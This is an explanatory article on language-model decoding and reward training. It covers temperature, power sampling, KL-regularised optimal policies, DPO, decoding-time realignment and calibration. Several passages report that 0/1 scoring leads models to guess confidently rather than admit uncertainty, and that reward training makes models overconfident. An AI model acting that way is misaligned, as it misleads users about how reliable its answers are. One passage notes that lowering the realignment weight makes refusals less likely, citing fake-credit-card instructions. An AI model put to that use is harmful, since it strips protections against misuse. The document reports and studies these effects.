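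Sampling from the power distribution is hard because nobody can compute the sum over all answers. Karan and Du avoid the sum with Metropolis–Hastings, which redraws everything after a random position in a draft, then decides at random whether to keep the new version. The chance of keeping it depends only on a ratio of probabilities, so the unknown sum cancels out. If the redrawn tokens are plain samples and the two versions have the same length, that chance is (p(new)/p(old))^(α−1), capped at 1. After enough rounds, the drafts follow the power distribution closely. Ji and colleagues put the computation at about 8.8 times that of ordinary sampling. Their own, faster method estimates ζ for a few candidate tokens by sampling some continuations of each.

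Karan and Du argue that the lookahead helps with reasoning, where a likely early token may lead only to improbable solutions. On several benchmarks, their sampler performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning. But the formula doesn't guarantee better answers. With the rewards from the small example (0 for AC, 0.5 for BC and 1 for BD), the average reward is 0.435 at T = 1, 0.485 with token-level sampling at T = 0.5, and 0.373 under the power distribution with α = 2. The power distribution does worst because the most probable answer, AC, has the lowest reward.

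### Does a low temperature make answers more accurate?

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 often has little effect on accuracy. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Renze and Guven that found no effect on multiple-choice problems. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 31.4% accuracy on maths problems at T = 0, 32.1% at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1. Each figure is based on 156 answers, so the best and worst settings differ by only four correct answers. The decline is clearer in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), where ministral-3 fell from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1 on engineering tasks, though two Gemma 4 models hardly changed.

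Above a temperature of 1, some models break down. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models on GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from 14 fields. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of responses that ran into the length limit or never gave a readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, but the share that finished with a wrong option did not rise. Later training affects how much a model loses. Llama-3.1-8B lost 38 points, and Hermes-3, which other developers trained from the same base model, lost 19.

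Truncation recovered most of the lost accuracy. On the fragile models, the best rule at T = 1.3 brought accuracy to within six points of its level at T = 0.7. On models that had kept their accuracy, no rule beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1. But La Rosa used only 50 questions per benchmark, and the results don't rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in longer tasks. At T = 1, coding agents fixed 33 to 37 of 100 software issues, whichever truncation rule they used. At T = 2, an agent running Qwen3.5-9B fixed none with top-p and 51 with *top-nσ*, a rule that keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest. Temperature scales the logits' standard deviation and the gaps between them by the same factor, so top-nσ keeps the same tokens at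 any temperature. In a separate writing test, top-p applied after temperature kept a median of 2 tokens per step at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2.

Benchmark averages hide how temperature affects individual questions. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the chance of success had a single peak. At T = 0 a model always gives the same answer, so its success rate is either 1 or 0. If that answer is right, the success rate starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises. If it is wrong, the rate starts at 0, peaks at some positive temperature and then falls. In the small example, BD's probability follows the second pattern, rising from 0 at T = 0 to a peak of 0.278 near T = 0.5, then falling to 0.27 at T = 1.

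A very low temperature therefore makes a model more consistent, which raises its score on questions where its greedy answer is right and lowers it on the rest. These gains and losses can largely cancel in an average, which may be why many benchmarks show little change between temperatures 0 and 1.

The best temperature can also vary within an answer. In *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used rewards for correct maths answers to train a small added network that sets the temperature for each token. It learned to set higher temperatures during uncertain reasoning and lower ones for calculations and final answers. With this network, Qwen3-4B averaged 40.9% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 39.6% at the best fixed temperature.

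### Does a high temperature make answers more creative?

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024), in *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, tested the claim on generated stories. Temperature correlated weakly with novelty and moderately with incoherence, but not with how cohesive or typical the stories were.

Studies of idea generation also find modest gains in variety at higher temperatures. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured how similar GPT-4o's product ideas were to one another, so lower scores mean more variety. The average was 0.382 at T = 0, 0.374 at T = 0.5 and 0.321 at T = 1. The difference between the first two could easily be chance. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to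 23, and the number of category combinations from 89 to 97. At T = 2 the text was often too garbled to classify.

The formula helps explain why the gains are small. Changing the temperature doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability at each step, so an unusual opening remains less likely than the obvious one. Raising it also adds randomness to every token, including those that spelling, grammar or the facts already determine.

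Raising the temperature produces unusual wording more reliably than it produces good new ideas. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) raised the temperature of OLMo-7B, an open base model, from 0.5 to 2. The share of unusual word sequences grew throughout that range, but a score that combined originality with quality improved only at first.

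## What "best" means, and how reward combines with the model's earlier probabilities

Temperature, voting and beam search use only the model's probabilities, so none of them can favour BD for its full marks. Choosing the best answer also requires a value for each outcome.

### Belief and choice

Suppose the next token is A 40% of the time and B 60%. A forecaster who wants the lowest cross-entropy loss should report those probabilities. Someone who has to name one token, and gets a point for being right, should say B every time. That earns 0.6 points on average, while saying B in 60% of cases and A in the rest earns 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Both people hold the same belief, but their best answers differ because they are scored differently.

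Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and can say "I don't know" for 0 points. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses nothing, answering is worth 0.6 points on average, so the model should answer. If an error loses 2 points, answering is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. In general, when an error loses k points, answering scores better than abstaining only if the model's confidence is above k/(1 + k), which is two thirds for k = 2.

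*Why Language Models Hallucinate* applies this reasoning to benchmarks. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best response, because even a 1% chance of a point is better than none. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. A model that admits uncertainty therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The paper recommends stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging t/(1 − t) points for an error. By that formula, an error costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper itself pairs 0.75 with a penalty of 2, which seems to be a slip.)

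The same arithmetic applies to training with a 0/1 reward, which favours guessing over abstaining however unlikely the guess is to be right. Models often state wrong answers without hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but 40.2% of the unhedged answers were still wrong. These figures are consistent with the argument about scoring, but they don't show that scoring is the cause, since a model could also pick up a confident tone from its training text.

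### The objective and its optimum

If average reward were all that mattered, the best policy in the small example would always answer BD. Reward training with a KL penalty also counts the distance from the reference model. For a given prompt, it maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β · Σ_y π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

over all distributions π on complete answers. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best π with calculus, in steps that amount to the following:

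1. A small increase in π(y) changes J at the rate r(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β.
2. At the optimum this rate is the same for every answer. If one answer had a higher rate than another, moving a little probability to it would raise J. Call the common rate c.
3. Solving for π(y) gives π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−1 − c/β).
4. The last factor is the same for every answer, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to 1.

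The optimum is therefore the *reward-tilted distribution*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Each answer keeps its old probability as a starting weight, and the reward multiplies that weight. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that nothing does better, using the same kind of substitution that works for temperature. Solving the formula for r(y) and putting the result into J gives

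J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. If a network can't represent π* exactly, the best it can do is make this divergence as small as possible.

In the small example with β = 1, the weights are 0.40 × 1 = 0.400 for AC, 0.33 × 1.649 = 0.544 for BC and 0.27 × 2.718 = 0.734 for BD. Dividing each by their sum, 1.678, gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

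| Answer | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0 | 0.400 | 0.238 | 0.122 | 0.000 |
| BC | 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.324 | 0.272 | 0.008 |
| BD | 1 | 0.270 | 0.437 | 0.606 | 0.992 |

At β = 1, the objective value is 0.518 for the tilted distribution and 0.435 for the unchanged reference model. It is −0.309 for always answering BD, because the KL penalty of 1.309 is larger than the reward of 1.

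β acts as a temperature for rewards. If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, π* would be the softmax of the rewards at temperature β. If instead the reward were the reference model's own log-probability, π* would be the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. Sharpening a model is thus a special case of reward training in which likelihood itself is the reward.

### Reward as evidence

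Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescaling. The formula for π* has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. The evidence is an imagined yes-or-no event, that the answer is good.

A likelihood can't exceed 1, so this reading needs rewards of zero or below. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the small example meets that condition and leaves π* unchanged. At β = 1 the likelihoods are then 0.37 for AC, 0.61 for BC and 1 for BD. If the reference model keeps sampling and a judge accepts each answer with that probability, 24% of the accepted answers are AC, 32% are BC and 44% are BD, which is π*.

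The Bayesian reading is sometimes literal. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With this reward and β = 1, π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

With most rewards the analogy is only formal. A preference score of 0.5 is not the log-probability of any event, so Fan calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood". Developers also choose β, whereas a real likelihood comes from an account of how the evidence arose. Halving β squares every likelihood, as if the judge had accepted the same answer twice. The update changes which answer the model gives, but does not necessarily make its beliefs about the world more accurate, because the "posterior" favours a false answer if the reward model overrates it.

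The Bayesian view separates two ways that training can go wrong: the target may be bad, or training may fail to reach it. Korbak and colleagues argue that plain reward maximisation has a bad target even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because nobody wants a model that can produce only one text. They acknowledge that their account offers little help in choosing β and did not explain why average reward in earlier experiments rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The formula for π* does produce that pattern for small tilts, where the gain in reward is about σ√(2·KL) and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model. In the small example at β = 1, both the estimate and the true gain are about 0.16.

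### Reward against probability

Dividing the tilted probability of one answer by that of another removes Z, which nobody can compute for a real model:

log [π*(y) / π*(y′)] = log [π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)] + (r(y) − r(y′)) / β

The first term is the old advantage in probability, and the second is the advantage in reward divided by β. For BD against AC at β = 1, the terms are −0.393 and 1. Their sum is 0.607, so BD ends up 1.8 times as likely as AC.

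GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out two consequences. One is that the ratio of two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies that ratio by about 22,000, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies it by about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Even a slight error in a reward model's scores can therefore determine which answer dominates the target.

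Two answers with the same reward also keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, however small β is. If the reference model gives one correct solution a probability of 20% and another 2%, and both get a reward of 1, the first remains ten times as likely as the second.

At low β, then, when two answers have different rewards, the one with the higher reward is almost always more probable. Answers with the same reward keep their old relative probabilities. Dymetman shows that with a 0/1 reward, as β approaches 0, π* approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. If five answers have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct, those three end up with 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Of all the distributions that give only correct answers, this one is the closest to the reference model.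 Sampling from it gives answers that are typical of the reference model's correct answers.

The formula also shows that, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, reward training that worked perfectly would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the trained model would be right 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

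Researchers disagree about whether to call this kind of concentration a collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer keeps some probability if the reference model gave it any. GX-Chen and colleagues call the concentration a result of the objective itself. These claims are compatible, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still possible, but no user will ever see it. For answers with equal rewards, though, "collapse" is too strong a word, because any answer that dominates the others in the target already dominated them in the reference model.

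GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from the log-ratio formula. It adds a small bonus to the reward of good answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. To offset a tenfold difference in probability, the bonus must be β log 10, or 0.0023 at β = 0.001. They report that this increased variety in language models and in models that design molecules, with no loss of quality.

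### From the whole answer to the next token

The tilted distribution covers complete answers, but a language model chooses one token at a time. The chain rule gives the token probabilities that would produce π*. Let s be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token and f a possible future. The *soft value* of s is

V(s) = β log Σ_f π_ref(f | s) · exp(r(s, f)/β)

Let Q(s, v) be the reward of the answer if v ends it, and otherwise the soft value of the text with v added. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write the optimal choice of token as

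π*(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · exp((Q(s, v) − V(s)) / β)

The value of a text also follows from the values one token later:

V(s) = β log Σ_v π_ref(v | s) · exp(Q(s, v)/β)

This last relation and the definition of Q together form the *soft Bellman equation*. A program can use it to work backwards from the rewards of finished answers to the first token.

In the small example at β = 1, the only future after A has reward 0, so the soft value of A is 0. The soft value of B is log(0.55 × e^0.5 + 0.45 × e^1) = 0.756. This is higher than the average reward after B under the reference model, 0.725, because the soft value gives better futures more weight. As β approaches 0, the soft value of B approaches 1, the reward of the best future. The weights for the first token are 0.4 × e^0 = 0.4 for A and 0.6 × e^0.756 = 1.278 for B, so B's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.762. After B, the probability of D rises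 from 0.45 to 0.574. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 0.437 for BD, as before.

A token's new logit is thus its old logit plus Q/β, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. Here the gap between the logits of B and A grows from 0.405 to 1.161. B itself receives no reward, but its logit rises relative to A's because of the rewards that can follow it, after subtracting the KL penalty for obtaining them. In this way, a model that outputs one token at a time can take the whole answer into account when choosing each token.

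After the tilt at β = 1, greedy decoding picks B and then D, and BD is also the most probable complete answer. The greedy answer, the mode and the best answer, which all differed for the reference model, are now the same.

Blondel and colleagues derive the soft Bellman equation directly from the chain rule and show that every reward on whole answers corresponds to exactly one set of such token scores. They note that computing the scores exactly requires going through every possible future, whereas a network has to estimate them from the text so far. If no logit is off by more than ε, the divergence from the target is at most 2Tε for answers of up to T tokens. With 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 20, which guarantees very little. Their experiments used models small enough for a computer to calculate the full sums. The theory shows that a model could plan over a whole answer,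 but not how well any large model does so.

The formula can also run in reverse, from a trained model to a reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, uses this to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. A comparison between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards, so β log Z cancels out. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, DPO minimises

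−log σ(β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β log [π(y′) / π_ref(y′)])

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a difference in reward into the chance that a judge prefers y. The quantity β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] is the model's *implicit reward*. It measures how much more likely training has made an answer, which is different from how likely the answer is. In the small example at β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.518 for AC, −0.018 for BC and 0.482 for BD. These are the original rewards minus 0.518.

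Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, split this reward among the tokens. Each token's share is the change in soft value when the model adds it, plus any reward the token earns directly. For BD, the shares are 0.239 for B and 0.244 for D, so B gets about half the credit even though the grader scores only finished answers. After preference training, searching for likely answers also partly favors rewarded ones, and the same researchers found that beam search improved the answers of DPO-trained models.

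However, Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the logits of any language model, even a base model never trained on a reward, are the optimal token scores for some reward. Because logits can always be read as future reward, that reading is informative about a particular model only if there is independent reason to think that its training used that reward and came close to the optimum.

### Does training reach the optimum?

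In practice, training may miss π*. Fan notes that common algorithms optimise substitutes for the objective and may not reach its exact optimum. The KL term is also only an estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that developers use various estimators and had never systematically studied how the choice affects training.

Sampling also limits what reward can do. Suppose the reference model gives a brilliant answer a probability of one in a trillion. At β = 0.01, with a reward of 1 for that answer and 0 for all others, the formula makes it almost certain. But actual training learns from answers the model samples, so it would probably never encounter this one, though it might reach it gradually if similar answers also earned some reward. Even in theory, an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative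 Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, point out that a target of this kind can only preserve or reweight what the reference model already contains.

The network may also be unable to represent π*, in which case a low β can favour the wrong compromise. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five answers above. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right mix of correct answers. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the third answer 88% of its probability. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the objective, although the first is much closer to the ideal mix. Dymetman argues that lowering β in real networks pushes training towards a few safe answers in the same way. His toy experiment shows that this mechanism can operate, but measurements on large models are needed to show how much it matters.

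The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the reference model.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many training recipes omit the KL penalty by setting β = 0. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes this as a common choice for tasks with verifiable rewards, including in large-scale training, though other large recipes keep the penalty. Developers who drop it argue that it restricts a model too much when the model needs to write long chains of reasoning.

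Without the penalty, the optimum changes from the tilted distribution to giving the highest-reward answer every time, if there is only one. If several answers tie for the highest reward, as correct answers do under a 0/1 reward, every way of dividing probability among them is equally good. For example, a model that always gives the same correct proof scores as well as one that gives a hundred different ones. How the model divides probability among the tied answers therefore depends on the course of training.

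Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path in a simplified model, in which each answer has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. If a_i is answer i's reward minus the current average, the log-ratio of two answers changes at the rate

d/dt log (p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

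An answer's learning signal is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so a common good answer gains faster than a rare one that is equally good. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.02, and a wrong one has 0.78. Both correct answers start with an advantage of 0.78, but their signals are 0.156 and 0.0156. The fourth column of the table shows the result of following the equation until 99% of answers are correct. For comparison, the third column shows the tilted distribution at β = 0.17, which also gives 99% correct answers.

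| Answer | Before training | With KL penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.984 |
| Rare correct answer | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| Wrong answer | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

The penalty keeps the ratio of the two correct answers at 10 to 1. Without it, the ratio grows to about 170 to 1, and the rare correct answer becomes less likely than it was before training, even though it received full reward every time the model produced it.

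Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, which is somewhat stronger than their equation supports. They write that it occurs even when rewards are equal, but if every answer has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. The feedback occurs only if some worse answers lower the average reward. They also describe the result as independent of KL regularisation, but a KL penalty changes the objective, so the equation no longer applies. Real networks also share parameters between answers, so training on one correct answer can make similar ones more likely.

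Their remedy is to divide each answer's reward by how often the answer appears among the current samples, which cancels the advantage of being common. The probabilities then become proportional to the rewards, so each of the two correct answers has a probability of one half. In a test on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good end points, this reduced the distance to the intended distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. But the probabilities then no longer depend on the reference model, so a clear proof and a clumsy one would become equally common if the checker passed both. To keep the clear proof more common, as it is in the reference model, developers would have to restore the KL penalty.

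## Temperature applied to a reward-trained model

Sampling from a reward-trained model still requires a temperature, T, so two settings shape the answer. Developers fix β, the strength of the KL penalty, during training, while T can change every time someone samples from the model. Lowering either one concentrates the model's probability on fewer answers. But a low T produces more of what the reward favoured only if training has already made the best answer the most likely one.

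### What T and β each change

The effect is easiest to see with a temperature on whole answers. Raising the reward-tilted distribution to the power 1/T gives

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y)/(βT))

Because T appears in both factors and β only in the second, lowering T strengthens the influence of both the old probabilities and the reward, while lowering β strengthens only the reward's. Compared with T = 1, a temperature T multiplies the log-ratio of any two answers' probabilities by 1/T, so it can widen or narrow the gap between them but never change which answer is more likely. Changing β can, because it alters only the reward's part of the log-ratio.

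The table starts with the small example after weak reward training, with β = 5, and shows what happens when T or β is then halved. The last column uses ordinary temperature, which acts on tokens.

| Answer | β = 5, T = 1 | T = 0.5, whole answers | β = 2.5, T = 1 | T = 0.5, each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.365 | 0.398 | 0.332 | 0.249 |
| BC | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.413 |
| BD | 0.301 | 0.271 | 0.334 | 0.338 |
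| Average reward | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 | 0.544 |

Halving β brings the three answers almost level and raises the average reward. Halving the whole-answer temperature lowers the average reward and gives nearly the distribution the reference model had before any reward training (0.400, 0.330 and 0.270). The close match is a coincidence of these numbers, but the shift toward AC is not, because AC was still the most likely answer after training and sharpening favors the most likely answer.

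The best answer is BD. As T approaches 0, the whole-answer version always gives AC instead. Greedy decoding gives BC, because B has a probability of 0.635 and C has a probability of 0.525 after B.

For greedy decoding to return BD, D must be more probable than C after B, which requires 0.27 · exp(1/β) to exceed 0.33 · exp(0.5/β). This holds when β is below 0.5 / log(0.33/0.27), or about 2.49. BD is then also the most probable complete answer, and lowering the whole-answer temperature helps. At β = 1, halving that temperature raises BD's probability from 0.437 to 0.542 and the average reward from 0.60 to 0.69.

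The same calculation works for any pair of answers. If the better one was a million times less likely under the reference model and its reward is higher by 1, β has to be below about 0.072 before it becomes the more likely of the two. If β is too high, no choice of T will make the better answer more likely than the other.

Real decoders apply temperature to each token rather than to whole answers, so these results are only a guide to what a user will see. In the last column of the table, ordinary per-token temperature makes AC rarer, whereas whole-answer temperature made it more common. The average reward happens to rise because the more likely first token, B, leads to the two rewarded answers. If the rewards had favoured AC, the same setting would have lowered the average reward.

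### Changing β after training

Training a new model for each value of β is expensive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, found a way to change its effective value afterwards. The ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) equals exp(r(y)/β) apart from a constant, so raising that ratio to a power λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ:

π*_(β/λ)(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · [π*(y) / π_ref(y)]^λ

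Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and 1 gives the trained model. Setting it above 1 approximates a model trained with a weaker penalty than the developers used.

The sum over all answers is again out of reach, so the program applies the idea to each token. It runs both models on the same text and combines their logits:

z = z_ref + λ · (z_trained − z_ref)

Temperature divides all of the trained model's logits by T, giving z_trained / T. This scales every gap between logits, including those that come from grammar or from facts learned in pretraining, whereas realignment scales only what reward training changed.

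Realignment by token is also an approximation, but a much closer one. In the small example, λ = 2 gives the model trained at β = 5 probabilities of 0.332, 0.334 and 0.334, which match training at β = 2.5 to three decimals. Even at λ = 50, BD gets 0.991, and the exact figure is 0.992. The totals realignment divides by are nearly the same for every answer. At λ = 2 they are 1.005 at the first step, 1.002 after B and 1 after A. The corresponding totals for a temperature of 0.5 vary much more, at 0.536, 0.501 and 1.

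Liu and colleagues checked the approximation by retraining. They trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1, simulated values from 0.2 down to 0.01, and had Google's PaLM 2 judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The realigned models performed much like models trained from scratch at the same values of β. Several lower values worked better than the original 0.1, so the penalty had been too strong.

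Raising λ too far causes other problems. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. It invented fewer claims at λ = 2 than at low λ, but at λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and added stray characters. When they asked Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at λ = 0 and refused at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but its words ran together. Anyone with the weights of both models can therefore lower λ to make refusals less likely, or raise it to make them more likely.

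The method roughly doubles decoding time and memory because it runs two models. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training one model to imitate the mixed probabilities. If developers trained without a KL penalty, there is no β for λ to divide. The program can still mix the logits, but the result is no longer the optimum for some other penalty.

### Calibration before and after reward training

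A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and so on for other confidence levels. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.10 means confidence differs from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average.

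Sharpening should worsen calibration even without changing any ranking, and early results fit that expectation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the pretrained model with the version that had received further training, using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The pretrained model was well calibrated, but calibration was significantly worse after the further training.

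*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had reported a similar loss of calibration in models trained with human feedback. Simply raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored it on three evaluations.

The formula for two temperatures shows why that could work, and when it can't. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single token, so token-level and whole-answer temperature are the same. Suppose a base model gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and reward training in effect raises these to the power 2.5 and rescales them to sum to 1. The first option rises to 0.73, and sampling at T = 2.5 returns it to 0.6. But if reward training changed which option is most likely, no temperature can change it back. The success of T = 2.5 is therefore evidence that, on those questions, training had mostly sharpened the model's existing probabilities. The paper warned that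 heavier reinforcement learning might cause damage that this would not repair.

Later work found that training on human feedback damages calibration by varying amounts. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a small add-on to predict a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods.

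*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models kept preferring confident phrases to hedged ones even at the highest temperatures available. The paper also scored such phrases with an open reward model. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training with such a reward model changes how phrases rank, and temperature leaves that ranking in place.

Recent models show the same loss. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The figures are averages over the six models.

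| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The damage varied widely between models. In the chat format, the larger Llama model's error rose from 0.057 to 0.109, while the smallest Gemma model's rose from 0.062 to 0.421.

The chat format adds to the problem because the tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence expressed in words, from "very low" to "very high", was on average 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore improves calibration without training.

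Instruction tuning includes both imitation and reward, so the table can't show which one does the harm. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating them by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The first two were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly overconfident.

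We would expect this from the loss functions. Training on text tends to correct overconfidence, as explained earlier, but rewarding good answers does not.

Nakkiran and colleagues also measured how confident models were in the meaning of an answer. They drew 50 samples per question, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated, including very small ones. When they reasoned step by step on maths problems, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, yet it had well under 100% of the samples. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network can adjust its confidence only if it can predict, before the first token, what its final answer will be, and that it usually can't do this when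 the calculation is long.

Reasoning also makes it unclear which probability to call the model's confidence. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) used the probability of the final answer token, which comes after the reasoning. If the reasoning concludes that the answer is B, the model is nearly certain to answer B, whether or not the reasoning is sound. That probability therefore measures how well the answer matches the reasoning, and is weak evidence that the answer is right.

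On a set of commonsense questions, Yaldiz and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model began with 80.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.168. Reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward raised accuracy to 83.8% and lowered the error to 0.148. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy to 81.3% and lowered the error to 0.060. Under reinforcement learning, the error fell mainly because accuracy rose, while confidence stayed close to 1. But the fine-tuned model answered without reasoning first, which may explain some of its advantage in calibration.

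On harder problems, the same kind of training increased overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, followed another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through reinforcement learning and tested it on competition maths. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model was solving more problems.

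Ma and colleagues then had the model state a confidence figure after its reasoning and rewarded those tokens separately from the answer. Across five maths benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, and accuracy matched ordinary reinforcement learning. Two earlier methods that combined calibration and correctness in one training signal were 3 to 4 points less accurate. So a reward-trained model can report its confidence well if developers reward that too, but the report is then another trained behaviour rather than a reading of the probabilities behind the answer.

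Those probabilities also become worse forecasts of text. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) tracked cross-entropy loss on held-out reference answers while they trained models on coding and translation. Under reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the loss climbed well above the base model's. They also tested a method that rewards a model when the internal features a network computes for its samples resemble those for reference answers. This method matched reinforcement learning on coding accuracy and lowered the loss, which suggests that higher accuracy doesn't require worse prediction.

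A base model can also help correct the calibration of later models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the confidence of a small pretrained model to adjust that of GPT-4o, which cut the calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep degrading calibration as long as evaluations measure only accuracy. If so, few developers have a reason to make such corrections.

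### Loss of variety across samples

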